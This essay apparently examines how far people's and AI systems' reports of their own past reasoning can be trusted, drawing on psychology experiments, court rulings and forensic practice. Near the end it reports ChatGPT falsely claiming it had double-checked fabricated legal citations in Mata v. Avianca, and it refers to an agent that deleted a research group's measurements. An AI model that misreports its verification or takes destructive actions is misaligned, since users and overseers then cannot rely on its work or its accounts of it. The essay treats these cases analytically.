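*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related argument that sceptics have mistaken the psychological causes of a decision process for the process itself, and have confused introspection with reasoning and retrospection. This may well be a fair defence of introspection as philosophers define it, but it is less help to the police officer from the earlier example, who wants to know, after the event, what caused the driver to keep going.

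The preference for the right-hand item isn't a general rule either. Rodway, Schepman and Lambert, in *Preferring the One in the Middle* (2012), found that people choosing from a row of similar items tended to pick the middle one. This doesn't contradict the shoppers' explanations, but it is a good reason not to rely much on one small study in one shop.

### Reasons for choices that people did not make

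In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested people's explanations of their choices without relying on subtle influences. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the fifteen rounds, he used a card trick to hand them the rejected photograph instead.

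In one experiment, participants chose between two faces, and researchers then secretly switched the chosen face for the rejected one before asking for reasons. Participants pointed out the switch at the time in only 13% of these rounds, or about a quarter if we include those who later said they had noticed something. In the rest, they explained why they preferred a face they had turned down, and some mentioned features that only the substituted face had, such as earrings. Explanations of real and switched choices were much alike in detail, emotion and confidence. The researchers called this effect choice blindness. They later repeated the experiment with jam and tea in a supermarket, where shoppers noticed no more than half of the switches, even between flavours as different as cinnamon apple and grapefruit.

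These results reminded many readers of older cases of confabulation. Doctors had used that word since about 1900 for the false memories of patients with memory disorders. Its modern use for invented reasons owes a lot to split-brain patients, in whom surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient a snow scene so that only the right half of his brain received it, and a chicken's claw so that only the left half did. His left hand, which the right half controls, pointed to a picture of a shovel, and his right hand pointed to a chicken. The left half, which controls speech, had no information about the snow. When they asked him why he had chosen those pictures, he said without hesitation that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken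 shed.

These experiments show more clearly than most that an explanation was wrong. But the subjects' brains could not pass the information to the part that was speaking, so the results can't show how often a driver with an intact brain also gives a wrong explanation.

There is now also doubt about how often people in choice-blindness experiments really miss the switches. In a Singapore study, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, participants pointed out 16.9% of the switches at the time, but 75% of participants had mentioned a problem at least once by the end. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, people who had picked a face in an identification task pointed out about 18.9% of the switches immediately and about 60.9% at some point.

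*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice that their choice has been switched but keep quiet about it. Forty-one people chose between colour photographs on a computer, which in eight rounds showed them the one they had not chosen, while a camera measured their pupils. They objected to 56% of the switches. Afterwards, the researchers told them about the switches and asked them to pick out the affected pairs from a sheet. They identified 83% of the switches they had not objected to, and picked only about 3% of the unaffected pairs. Their pupils had also widened at the switched pictures, whether or not they objected, as pupils do when people are surprised.

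Ten participants never objected to the wrong pictures. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight of the ten said they had given reasons for the picture in front of them. These people had answered the question as it was put to them and weren't sincerely mistaken about their choice.

In a second experiment, with black-and-white faces like those in the original study, participants later identified only 29% of the switches they had not reported at the time, and wrongly identified about 9% of the other pairs as switched. Their pupils also widened, but an earlier research team had interpreted the same reaction as a sign of mental effort without awareness. The evidence that people noticed switches without saying so is therefore strong for the colour photographs but weaker for faces, and many people in the 2005 study may have missed the switch.

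Either way, someone listening to the explanations could not have told which ones were for a real choice and which followed a switch. But we can't use choice blindness to estimate how often people give false reasons for what they actually did, because the experimenter first misleads them about what that was. It is mainly a warning about interviews that start from a false premise. If the officer had asked, "Why did you speed up when you saw him?", the driver might have explained her acceleration even if she had kept to a steady speed.

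The style of interview can make a large difference. In *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (2013), Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with faces, but after some choices an interviewer helped participants describe how they had made them. The interviewer led them back to the moment of choosing, asked what they had seen and done, step by step, and steered them away from general opinions and justifications. Participants detected 80% of the switches that followed such help. This shows that people can remember much more about a choice than a quick "why?" brings out. It doesn't prove that the reasons they gave were the true ones, because going over a choice in detail probably also fixes the face in memory.

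### Thoughts that people attended to

K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon offered an account of when to trust verbal reports in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). Someone working on a task holds some information in short-term memory, roughly what she is attending to at that moment. She can say this aloud as she works, or recall it soon afterwards if the task was brief. She can't report what she never attended to. If an interviewer asks for it anyway, or asks why she did something, she has to infer an answer.

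Someone multiplying 24 by 36 in her head may say aloud, "four times 36 is 144, twenty times 36 is 720, so 864". A psychologist can check this against her answer, the mistakes she makes, and how long each step takes. By contrast, hardly anyone can say how they retrieved their mother's maiden name, which just came to them.

On this account, the stocking interviews asked shoppers about something they had never attended to. Nisbett and Wilson would probably agree. They accept that people know what they are attending to, what they currently feel and what they intend, and that people can often report the intermediate results of their thinking. One of their examples comes from a 1931 experiment in which participants had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. Within a minute of the experimenter casually brushing against a cord, most participants found the solution,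 which was to swing one cord as a pendulum. One participant, a psychology professor, reported a mental image of monkeys swinging from trees. Nisbett and Wilson accept that he had the image but doubt that it was how he solved the problem. Both sides could therefore accept the driver's report, "I saw him", and would disagree mostly about the explanation, "so I kept going".

Asking people to think aloud might change how they think. Fox, Ericsson and Best pooled 94 studies that compared people who talked while they worked with people who worked in silence (*Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?*, 2011). Simply saying their thoughts aloud had practically no effect on how well people did (the average correlation was −0.03), although it tended to slow them down. Asking people to explain or justify what they were doing did change their performance, usually for the better.

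People solve problems equally well while thinking aloud, but that doesn't show that what they say is complete or true. Asking them to explain themselves does affect their performance, which it shouldn't if they were only reporting thoughts they already had. Apparently people do some new thinking when they explain themselves, and a listener can't tell from the answer afterwards which thoughts are old and which are new.

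### People who knew what had mattered

The strongest recent evidence for self-reports comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Their method avoids the problem that each person sees only one version of the situation. In the first two studies, every participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent. A table described each home by nine features, such as size, kitchen and nearby traffic. The researchers then calculated how much weight on each feature would best predict that person's choices. Someone who nearly always takes the larger home, whatever the kitchen is like, has a high weight on size.

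Participants learned only after their last choice that they would have to say how much each feature had mattered to them. The average correlation between the weights they reported and the weights estimated from their choices was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in the other. A third study used real films, described by features such as plot and dialogue, and participants had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen. The correlation in that study was 0.57.

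About half of the participants in the home studies had used just one feature, and it is easy to remember caring only about price or size. Without these participants, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes. Their average guess was 0.44, and only three guessed as high as 0.80.

Morris and colleagues then used a much tougher outside-observer test than Nisbett and Wilson had. Each observer saw all of one participant's choices and earned more money for working out the weights more accurately. The participants had no such reward but still did better than the observers, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so the observers scored about 0.63 and 0.32.

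The participants evidently knew something that wasn't in the record of their choices. They may have remembered how they weighed the options, or they may have relied on older knowledge about themselves, such as "I'd hate to live somewhere small". The researchers think this older knowledge is unlikely to account for everything, though they don't claim to have ruled it out, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers who resembled their participant in background did no better than others.

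People were worse at saying how they had combined the features. Some had weighted the features and added them up, while others had used a shortcut, such as counting every feature they cared about equally. Between 35% and 47% of participants described their method entirely correctly. Guessing would have produced about 17%, so participants knew something about how they had chosen.

These people did much better than the shoppers because the influences on their choices were easier to notice. The features that could influence them were displayed in labelled rows, and all were sensible reasons for choosing a home. They had to wait seven seconds before each choice and were told at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. Nisbett and Wilson, by contrast, had looked for causes that people would miss. Neither set of experiments is a fair sample of ordinary decisions, so we can't simply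 apply the error rate from either one to the driver.

The participants were also reporting on a pattern across 100 choices, which is what a weight describes. The model does not explain why someone took the left-hand home in round 37. The participants were right about what had generally counted with them over the past quarter of an hour or so, which is closer to a short-lived tendency than to the cause of a single act. The officer has only one act to ask about, and the study does not show that people are as accurate about why they did one particular thing.

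### What delay adds

In nearly all of these experiments, people answered within seconds or minutes. Nisbett and Wilson expected reports to get worse with time, because people forget what was present and fill the gaps from their general theories. They also expected later explanations to be more stereotyped.

People can misremember even their own opinions. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Goethals and Reckman (1973), who asked high-school students for their views on 30 issues, including whether to bus children to different schools to achieve racial integration. A week or two later, students who agreed about busing met in groups of three to discuss it. A fourth student, secretly working for the experimenters, argued persistently and persuasively against their shared view, and most of the students who had supported busing came to oppose it.

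The experimenters then asked all the students to recall their original opinions as exactly as possible, and reminded them that they would check the answers against the first questionnaire. Students who hadn't been in a discussion remembered their opinions accurately. The former supporters of busing recalled, on average, having opposed it, and more strongly than the students who really had. No student said the discussion had changed their mind.

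The students seem to have started from their current opinions and assumed they had always held them. This would work well for most opinions, which don't change much in two weeks, but it fails when something has changed a person's mind without her noticing, as an accident might. A month after the collision, the driver may think cyclists are unpredictable and sincerely recall that she had always thought so. That would conflict with her first explanation, which would deserve more weight even though it too came after the crash.

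Knowing how things turned out causes a related error, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In *I Knew It Would Happen* (1975), Fischhoff and Beyth asked students to estimate the probabilities of various outcomes of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. Later they asked the same students to recall their estimates. The students tended to recall higher estimates than they had given for outcomes they believed had happened. The driver now knows that the cyclist didn't stop, so she may remember a doubt she never had. The officer has the same problem when he judges what she must have foreseen.

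Psychologists can shorten the delay between a thought and the report of it by using experience sampling, in which a pager or phone goes off at random moments during the day and the person notes what was in her mind just before. Killingsworth and Gilbert used this method with 2,250 adults in *A Wandering Mind Is an Unhappy Mind* (2010). They found that people were thinking about something other than what they were doing in 47% of the samples, a figure few people could have worked out from memory.

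In *What to Do on Spring Break?* (2003), Wirtz and colleagues sampled students' experiences during their spring break and later asked them to recall it. The students remembered the holiday as both more enjoyable and more unpleasant than they had rated it at the time. Their memories predicted whether they wanted to repeat it better than those earlier ratings did. A distorted memory can therefore be good evidence of what someone will want next, even when it is poor evidence of what they felt at the time.

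Experience sampling, in which people note their thoughts when a pager goes off, is unlikely to capture the moment an investigator later cares about. Even if it did, the note would record a thought but not its effect on the choice. Sampling can still supply a prior for what someone was thinking. If a few weeks of notes showed that the driver usually thought about things other than driving on her way to work, the officer would have reason to doubt that she had considered what the cyclist would do.

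### When people's reports do well and badly

People report most accurately when they are asked what happened, soon afterwards, about something that held their attention. They are also good at naming causes that are conspicuous and plausible. If a stranger walks up to a man, hits him and leaves, the man will be right about why he dislikes the stranger, but any witness could give the same reason.

Training similarly helps people report their reasons accurately. In studies of clinical psychologists and stockbrokers, the weights they said they gave to test scores or earnings at least partly matched the weights implied by their actual judgements. Nisbett and Wilson point out that these people had learned explicit rules for such judgements and may have been reciting them. Likewise, a surgeon asked why she operated may be repeating a textbook rule rather than recalling her own reasoning.

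People are bad at reporting their reasons when the actual cause seems too trivial to be a reason. Few would accept that they preferred a nightgown because of where it was lying, or that they misjudged the size of one object because they had just looked at another. People also tend to overlook things that didn't happen. If a colleague never greets someone, she may sense that he dislikes her but attribute that impression to something he once said. Tone of voice and posture are easy to miss because there are few words for them. People also expect large effects to have large causes. Insomniacs blamed stress or chronic anxiety for their bad nights and overlooked an overheated room or a cigarette before bed.

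Motives and suggestion make these reports less accurate. Morris and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to choices about other people, because people may not want to know about their own prejudices or admit to them. A leading question can suggest the answer, and under enough pressure some people confess to crimes they didn't commit. Asking what someone would do another time raises a separate problem, since people often fail to act as they sincerely intend.

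The officer would therefore do best to question the driver at the roadside rather than a month later, and to have her go through the last few seconds in order before he asks why she did anything. She could remember thinking that the other driver was going to stop, but almost any driver would say that in her place. And if she kept going because the car in front did, or because nothing in the previous ten minutes had made her brake, she wouldn't think of either as a reason.

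In the studies by Morris and colleagues, people's accuracy in reporting the reasons for their choices ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. It would therefore help to know whose reports are accurate. The researchers gave participants questionnaires about how much they reflect on themselves and how much insight they think they have, and tests of reasoning and attention, but none of these reliably predicted who would be right.

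## How do courts decide what someone was thinking?

A court can't rerun events with other people, as psychologists do in experiments. It usually has one act by one person to consider, and it must reach a decision even if the evidence is poor. In 1477, the English judge Thomas Brian thought that courts shouldn't try to determine what someone was thinking. A man who had taken someone's crops pleaded that the owner had told him to look at them and take them at an agreed price if he liked them, and that he had liked them. Brian rejected the plea because the man had never told the owner that he liked them. He held that a man's thought can't be tried, because even the devil doesn't know it. The plea would have been good if the two had agreed that the buyer would signal his approval to a third person and he had done so, because that was a matter of fact.

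Lord Justice Bowen gave the standard reply four centuries later, in the Court of Appeal's *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885). A company's directors had invited the public to lend it money, supposedly to alter its buildings, buy horses and vans, and develop the supply of fish, but they really wanted the money to pay pressing debts. Edgington, who had lost money on his loan, sued them for deceit, which requires a false statement of fact. The directors argued that the circular stated only an intention. Bowen answered that a man's state of mind is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion", although it is very difficult to prove.

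The judges worked out what the directors were thinking largely from the company's finances. The company owed £5,000 to its bankers, £5,000 to another lender and large sums to tradesmen, and would soon have to pay £3,500 in mortgage instalments. The directors had attended the board meetings that discussed all this. Under cross-examination, they hardly denied knowing that much of the loan would be used to pay debts.

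Edgington's own reasoning was also in dispute. He swore that the stated purposes had influenced him, but he admitted that he would not have lent the money without also believing, wrongly, that the company's property secured the loan. The judges held that the false statement needed to be only one cause of his decision to lend. Bowen believed Edgington's account partly because the first thing anyone asks about a loan is what it is for. But an outside observer would have guessed the same reason, so its plausibility is weak evidence that Edgington had it in mind.

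### Inferring thoughts from conduct

People usually foresee the obvious results of what they do, so their conduct can be better evidence of intention than their denials. It is hard to decide how far to take this inference. In *DPP v Smith* (1960), a man with stolen goods in his car accelerated while a policeman was clinging to it. The policeman fell into the path of other traffic and died. The House of Lords held that Smith was guilty of murder if a reasonable person would have foreseen serious harm, whatever Smith himself had foreseen.

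Parliament changed this with section 8 of the *Criminal Justice Act 1967*, which applies in England and Wales. A court or jury no longer has to infer that a defendant intended or foresaw a result merely because it was a natural and probable consequence of his actions. It must decide from all the evidence whether he did. His account of his thinking is part of that evidence, along with what he did, what he could see and what he had to gain. If his sanity is in doubt, psychiatrists may also testify.

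Some offences don't require courts to decide what the defendant was thinking. In England, the driver in the earlier example would be guilty of careless driving if her driving fell below what we would expect of a competent and careful driver. A magistrate could convict her on the dashboard footage even while accepting that she thought the cyclist would stop.

For centuries, English courts refused to hear sworn evidence from the people with the most at stake, because judges assumed they would be too tempted to lie. The parties to most civil cases could not testify until 1851, and criminal defendants generally could not until 1898. Modern courts let them testify, but have developed narrower rules for situations where self-reports are especially likely to mislead.

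### Present thoughts and remembered ones

American courts generally exclude hearsay, meaning a statement that someone made outside the trial and that a party offers as proof of what it asserts, because the speaker was not under oath and the other side may never get to question her. Federal Rule of Evidence 803(3), reproduced in H2O's *803(3)*, makes an exception for statements of a "then-existing" state of mind, such as a motive, intent or plan. The exception does not cover a statement of memory or belief offered to prove the thing remembered or believed, unless it concerns the terms or validity of the speaker's will. If a woman tells her sister "I'm going to leave him", the sister can repeat this in court to show that she planned to leave. If she says "last month I was planning to leave him", the sister cannot use this exception to repeat it as proof of last month's plan.

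vLex's *§ 33.06 Present Mental Condition*, part of a legal textbook, gives the usual reasons for the exception. The speaker doesn't have to remember anything, she is unlikely to misperceive her own thoughts, and her words may be the only evidence of them. The claim about misperception is reasonable for plans and for thoughts that she is attending to as she speaks. It is much less convincing for motives, which the rule also covers, since many of the people in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments were wrong about what had moved them only minutes earlier.

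The leading case on remembered facts is *Shepard v. United States* (1933). Zenana Shepard, the wife of an army doctor in Kansas, collapsed in May 1929. Two days later, she asked her nurse to fetch a bottle of whisky and said she had drunk from it just before her collapse. She asked whether enough was left to test for poison, and added, "Dr. Shepard has poisoned me." She died in June, and a jury convicted her husband of murder after hearing the nurse repeat those words.

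The prosecution had offered them as a dying declaration, another exception to the hearsay rule. Justice Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the Supreme Court, held that this exception requires the speaker to have given up hope of surviving. Mrs Shepard had seemed to be recovering, and two weeks after the conversation she was still asking a doctor to confirm that he would get her well. The prosecution also argued that her words showed a wish to live, which would count against the defence's theory of suicide. Cardozo replied that no jury could treat the accusation only as evidence of her wish to live and ignore the rest of what she said.

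Cardozo also distinguished statements of intention from statements of memory. In an 1892 life insurance dispute, the Court had allowed a man's letters stating his intention to travel with someone called Hillmon to be used as evidence that he had gone. Cardozo said that ruling was as far as courts had been willing to go. Mrs Shepard's words "faced backward, and not forward", and concerned what someone else had done. If courts ignored the distinction, he warned, little would remain of the rule against hearsay. Anyone who reports a past event also expresses a present memory of it, so a lawyer could pass off almost any report as evidence of the speaker's current state of mind.

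If the driver had told her passenger "I think he's going to stop" as they approached the junction, the passenger could repeat it in an American court to show what she thought. Rule 803(3) would not cover her later answer to the officer, "I thought he was going to stop." Another exception covers remarks about a startling event by someone still under the stress of it (official text on govinfo, 2011), and it might apply if she spoke immediately after the collision. Prosecutors can also generally use a defendant's own statements against her. She could in any case describe her past thoughts from the witness stand, under oath and subject to cross-examination, because the restriction is on second-hand accounts.

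### An inventor's account of her idea

For US patents applied for before 16 March 2013, the right to an invention could depend on who had thought of it first. Patent lawyers use "conception" for the moment when an inventor forms a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. Nobody else can observe that moment, and an inventor may gain a fortune by claiming it happened a few months earlier.

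Courts do not accept an inventor's testimony about conceiving an invention unless other evidence supports it. In *Mahurkar v. C. R. Bard* (1996), the Federal Circuit, the appeal court for patent cases, traced this requirement to a fear that inventors would be tempted to remember facts that helped them. That concern applies to honest witnesses as well as liars. The court weighs all the relevant evidence under a "rule of reason", and nobody needs to have witnessed the moment of insight.

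In *Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr Laboratories* (1994), rival drug companies challenged patents on using the drug AZT against HIV. They argued that two government scientists who had tested the drug on the virus in human cells were also inventors. Burroughs Wellcome's scientists had drafted a patent application before they received the test results. The court held that inventors must have a complete idea of the treatment but do not have to know that it will work. It accepted the draft as proof that the company's scientists had already had that idea, and upheld five of the six patents on that basis.

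In *Hahn v. Wong* (1989), the parties disputed whether an inventor had made a working version of his invention by a certain date. Two colleagues stated that they had read and understood pages of his laboratory notebook by then. The Federal Circuit held that this proved only that the pages existed, not that the work described in them had taken place. Proof that the pages existed would have been much more useful for showing conception, because it is hard to write down a complete invention without having thought of it.

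Some honest inventors who worked alone and kept poor records no doubt lose under this rule. Courts accept this because the inventor could have shown someone the idea at the time. The driver had no such opportunity, so it would be unfair to disbelieve her just because she has no note of what she thought.

### A prosecutor's reasons for removing jurors

Lawyers in American trials can remove a limited number of prospective jurors without giving a reason. In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors may not use these strikes to remove people because of their race. If the defence shows some sign of discrimination, the prosecutor has to give a race-neutral reason, and the judge then decides whether it is genuine. In *Purkett v. Elem* (1995), the Court held that the prosecutor's reason does not even have to be plausible to meet this requirement. The prosecutor in that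 case met it by saying he had struck a man for his long, unkempt hair, moustache and beard. The outcome therefore depends mostly on the judge's decision about what motivated the prosecutor.

An effective way to test a prosecutor's stated reason for striking a Black juror is to check whether the prosecutor applied it to everyone. *Miller-El v. Dretke* (2005) established that if the reason applies equally well to a white juror the prosecutor kept, that is evidence of discrimination. The two jurors don't have to be otherwise identical, since no two people are. The Court also refused to let judges uphold a strike by supplying a better reason than the one the prosecutor gave.

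*Foster v. Chatman* (2016) concerned the 1987 Georgia trial of Timothy Foster, a Black man facing the death penalty. The prosecutors struck all four Black people who remained eligible for the jury, and the trial judge originally accepted their reasons. The prosecutors said that one of the four, Marilyn Garrett, was divorced and, at 34, too young. But they had kept three of the four divorced white candidates and eight white candidates under 36, including a 21-year-old who served on the jury.

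Foster's lawyers later obtained the prosecution's file through a public records request. Someone had highlighted the Black candidates' names in green and put all five who were then on the list at the top of a page headed "definite NO's". Garrett was among them, although the prosecutors had told the trial court that they had decided only at the last minute to strike her. The Supreme Court ruled in Foster's favour, seven to one. The comparison with white candidates would have been strong evidence even without the notes, but notes made at the time are rarely so direct.

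There was no such file in *Flowers v. Mississippi* (2019). The same prosecutor had tried Curtis Flowers six times for the same four murders, and in those trials the state struck 41 of the 42 Black candidates it could have struck. At the sixth trial, the prosecution put a total of 145 questions to five Black candidates it struck, and a total of twelve to the eleven white people who served. It struck Carolyn Wright, a Black woman, partly because she knew several defence witnesses. Some white candidates also knew several people involved in the case, but the prosecutor asked them few or no follow-up questions about those connections.

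The Court ruled for Flowers on the combined evidence, without deciding whether any one part would have been enough. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, pointing out that Wright had worked with Flowers's father and that the shop where the murders took place had once sued her, which he considered ample reason to strike her. His objection shows the weakness of comparing real people, who differ in many ways at once. Morris and colleagues could separate such influences because each participant made so many choices, but a prosecutor makes far fewer. The 41 strikes helped because they came from the same man over many years, but they are evidence about a pattern. Courts usually limit the use of a person's past behaviour to show why or how he acted on a particular occasion.

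A failed comparison doesn't show that the prosecutor lied. Justice Thurgood Marshall warned in *Batson* that unconscious racism might lead a prosecutor to see a Black candidate as "sullen" when he would not have thought so of a white candidate who behaved the same way. Such a prosecutor resembles the biased panel member in Bortolotti's example. The *Batson* procedure tests for purposeful discrimination, so it is poorly suited to this case. In 2018, Washington State's highest court adopted General Rule 37, which doesn't require any finding about purpose. Under the rule, a judge must refuse the strike if an objective observer could view race as a factor in it.

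### What a patient would have decided

Jerry Canterbury was nineteen when he had back surgery in 1959. He fell from his hospital bed the next day and was partly paralysed. His surgeon had not told him that the operation carried about a 1% risk of paralysis. In a case like this, the patient must show both that the surgeon should have warned him and that the warning would have led him to refuse the operation. If he would have agreed to it anyway, the surgeon's silence made no difference.

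In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the federal appeals court in Washington considered how to determine what a patient would have decided if his surgeon had warned him of a risk. Its main test was what a prudent person in the patient's position would have decided. The court didn't rely mainly on the patient's own answer because it would be little better than a guess, made after the harm had occurred, and would expose the surgeon to the patient's hindsight and bitterness. The patient may still testify, but his testimony doesn't settle the matter.

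The American test depends on what a prudent person would have decided, so it would probably count against a patient whose unusual dread of paralysis might really have led him to refuse an operation that most prudent people would accept. Under section 5D(3) of the New South Wales Civil Liability Act 2002, a court must instead decide what this particular person would have done, but may not admit anything he said about it after suffering the harm, except to the extent that it goes against his interest.

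Likelihood ratios can explain the exception. Nearly every injured patient who sues will say "I would have refused", whether or not it is true, so the statement is weak evidence. A patient who says "I would have gone ahead anyway" damages his own claim, and few people would say so if it were false.

Without the patient's later statements, the judge has to rely on things like how much he needed the operation, what he asked beforehand, and how he responded to other risks. In *Neal v Ambulance Service of New South Wales* (2008), the state's Court of Appeal considered whether a drunk man with a head injury would have accepted treatment if he had been taken to hospital. His uncooperative behaviour that night counted against him, and he lost.

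Both rules concern a choice the patient never faced, so his statement is about a disposition rather than a thought he had. The researchers' warning about hindsight applies especially to such statements. The driver at least has a moment to remember, but if the officer asked her whether she would have braked had the cyclist been a child, she could only predict her behaviour with the accident in mind.

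### Confessions

A statement against the speaker's interest can be unreliable. In 1660, a servant named John Perry confessed that he, his mother and his brother had robbed and killed his missing employer. A court had all three hanged, and the employer came home in 1662. Partly because of cases like this, many American courts will not convict on a confession alone.

*Opper v. United States* (1954) sets out the federal version of the rule. A businessman admitted to investigators that he had paid a government employee who was involved in buying goods he supplied. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors need independent evidence that tends to show such an admission is trustworthy, but that this evidence does not have to prove the whole crime by itself. The Court upheld his conviction because enough other evidence supported what he had said.

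In *Opper*, the Court reasoned that the conditions under which people confess can distort their accounts. A suspect is under strain, the police may be overzealous, and an enemy or accomplice may have his own motives. The Court noted that statements made before a crime don't have these weaknesses and don't need the same support. As with the state-of-mind exception to hearsay, courts treat a plan announced in advance less strictly than an explanation given afterwards.

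A confession often contains the only direct account of what the suspect intended. If other evidence confirms that he bought a knife and was in the house, it is more reasonable to believe him when he says he meant to kill. But this is true only if the confirmed details came from his own memory.

In *The Substance of False Confessions* (2010), the law professor Brandon Garrett examined the cases of 40 people who had confessed to crimes before DNA tests cleared them. In 38 of the cases, the police had reported that the confession contained specific details of the crime, often ones that supposedly only the culprit could have known. These people were innocent, so they must have learned the details from someone else, and the police were usually the most likely source. Officers may show a suspect photographs, take him to the scene, or correct him until his account fits.

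In Virginia in 1983, Earl Washington, a man with an intellectual disability, confessed to the rape and murder of Rebecca Williams. Williams was white, but Washington first said she was Black, and changed his answer after an officer asked again. He also said he had stabbed her two or three times, but the killer had stabbed her 38 times. The typed statement still included convincing details, and a jury sentenced him to death. He came within nine days of execution, and DNA evidence later cleared him.

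The jury had good reason to think that an innocent man would be unlikely to know such details. But it didn't know that he could have learned them during the interrogation. That possibility made an innocent man almost as likely to give the details as a guilty one. Garrett's cases are not a random sample of confessions, so we can't use them to estimate how often people confess falsely. But they show that a detailed match between a statement and the known facts doesn't corroborate the statement if the speaker could have learned those facts from the questioner.

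Recording the whole interrogation lets a court see who mentioned each fact first. Investigators can also withhold some details and see whether the suspect supplies them. The same precautions would make sense for the agent that deleted the measurements. If the research group shows the agent the command log before asking what happened, an answer that matches the log gives the group no reason to trust what the agent says about its reasoning.

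### What AI systems have told courts about themselves

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger sued an airline, and his lawyers filed a document citing court decisions that did not exist. One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had got the decisions from ChatGPT. He had asked it whether one of the decisions, *Varghese*, was real, and it said yes. When he asked for its source, ChatGPT apologised for the confusion and said that it had double-checked and found the case, and that the case was available in two legal databases. It also said that the other decisions were real.

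Judge P. Kevin Castel checked with the court that had supposedly decided *Varghese*, and it had no record of the case. He fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the fake decisions after others questioned them. ChatGPT's claim to have double-checked is the closest thing in these cases to a false report of past reasoning. Castel didn't need to decide what had gone on in the model, because anyone could check whether the decisions existed.

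In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a judge in a New York estates court questioned a chatbot himself. A financial expert had used Microsoft's Copilot to check his calculation of a trust's losses, but he couldn't remember what he had typed or say how Copilot reached its results. The judge asked Copilot what $250,000 in a certain fund would have grown to by 2021. On three court computers, it gave $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little over $951,000. He also asked whether its calculations were reliable enough for court, and Copilot replied that experts should always verify them.

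The judge quoted that reply with apparent approval, and ruled that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, so that the court can hold a hearing on whether to admit it. Copilot's advice was sensible, but it was poor evidence about Copilot, because a company can train a model to recommend expert checking whether or not its arithmetic is accurate. The three calculations were much better evidence because, as with Regnault's thermometers, their disagreement was enough to show that at least one was wrong.

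Neither ruling decided what an AI system's report of its own reasoning is worth as evidence. As of October 2026, there appears to be no ruling from 2025 or 2026 on whether such a report about past reasoning is admissible or how much it can prove.

It is also unclear which rules would apply. Under the federal rules, only a person can make a hearsay statement. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), an appeal court held that a map marker placed automatically by Google Earth was not hearsay, because no person had asserted the location. The hearsay rule would therefore probably not stop a member of the research group from testifying that the agent "told" her it thought the file was a copy. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin argues that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying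 that ChatGPT had identified the defendant as the culprit. He proposes extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI systems and using the existing exceptions to determine which ones courts can admit. An agent's account of its earlier thoughts would then presumably face the same objection as a person's remembered thoughts.

The federal committee responsible for the evidence rules has tried a different approach. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Judge Jesse Furman (2026) explains that the hearsay rule seems unsuitable because its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. People can ask a chatbot further questions, as Schwartz and the *Weber* judge both did, but it isn't under oath and faces no penalty for a false answer.

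The committee instead proposed Rule 707 and published it for comment in August 2025. It would apply the reliability standards for expert witnesses to AI output that a party offers without an expert. The committee declined to advance it in May 2026 after mixed comments, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that month that no version could take effect for more than three years. In June, the body above the committee sent the draft back for further study, according to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that on 15 October the committee heard from panels of experts in Boston, who struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary software.

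Even if the draft took effect, it might not cover the agent's explanation. It applies only to output that would count as expert testimony if a human witness gave it, and a witness explaining her own actions usually isn't testifying as an expert. If a judge did apply it, the committee's draft note recommends considering whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar enough to the case, what records it keeps or deletes, and whether others can reproduce its output. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude that result unless an expert can point to something like validation studies with a low error rate. For the agent's explanation, such studies would have to test how accurately the agent reports its own reasoning, since a model that is excellent at managing files may still be wrong about why it deleted one.

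## How do forensic experts reconstruct a past state of mind?

Judges and jurors usually decide for themselves what a defendant was thinking. If he claims he was insane, a psychiatrist or psychologist normally examines him first. The examination may take place weeks or months later, when his condition may be much better or worse, but the expert still has to give an opinion on his state of mind at the time of the act.

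The legal test differs from place to place. Under the M'Naghten rule, which English judges laid down in 1843 and many American states follow in some form, a defendant is not responsible if a disease of the mind kept him from knowing what he was doing or that it was wrong. The American Law Institute's later test also excuses someone who lacked substantial capacity to control his conduct. Under either test, the expert has to decide whether the defendant had a mental disorder at the time, whether it was connected to what he did, and whether that connection meets the legal standard. Norway's 2020 rule requires only a severe enough condition at the time of the act, whether or not it was connected to the act.

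### The evaluation, step by step

Suppose a man attacks his neighbour and says that voices told him to. The American Academy of Psychiatry and the Law's *AAPL Practice Guideline for Forensic Psychiatric Evaluation of Defendants* (2014) describes how to evaluate such a claim.

The expert begins by telling him who hired her and who will learn what he says. She then asks for his account of events before, during and after the attack, including what he thought, why he acted, and whether he experienced anything abnormal. The guideline recommends quoting his own words in the report.

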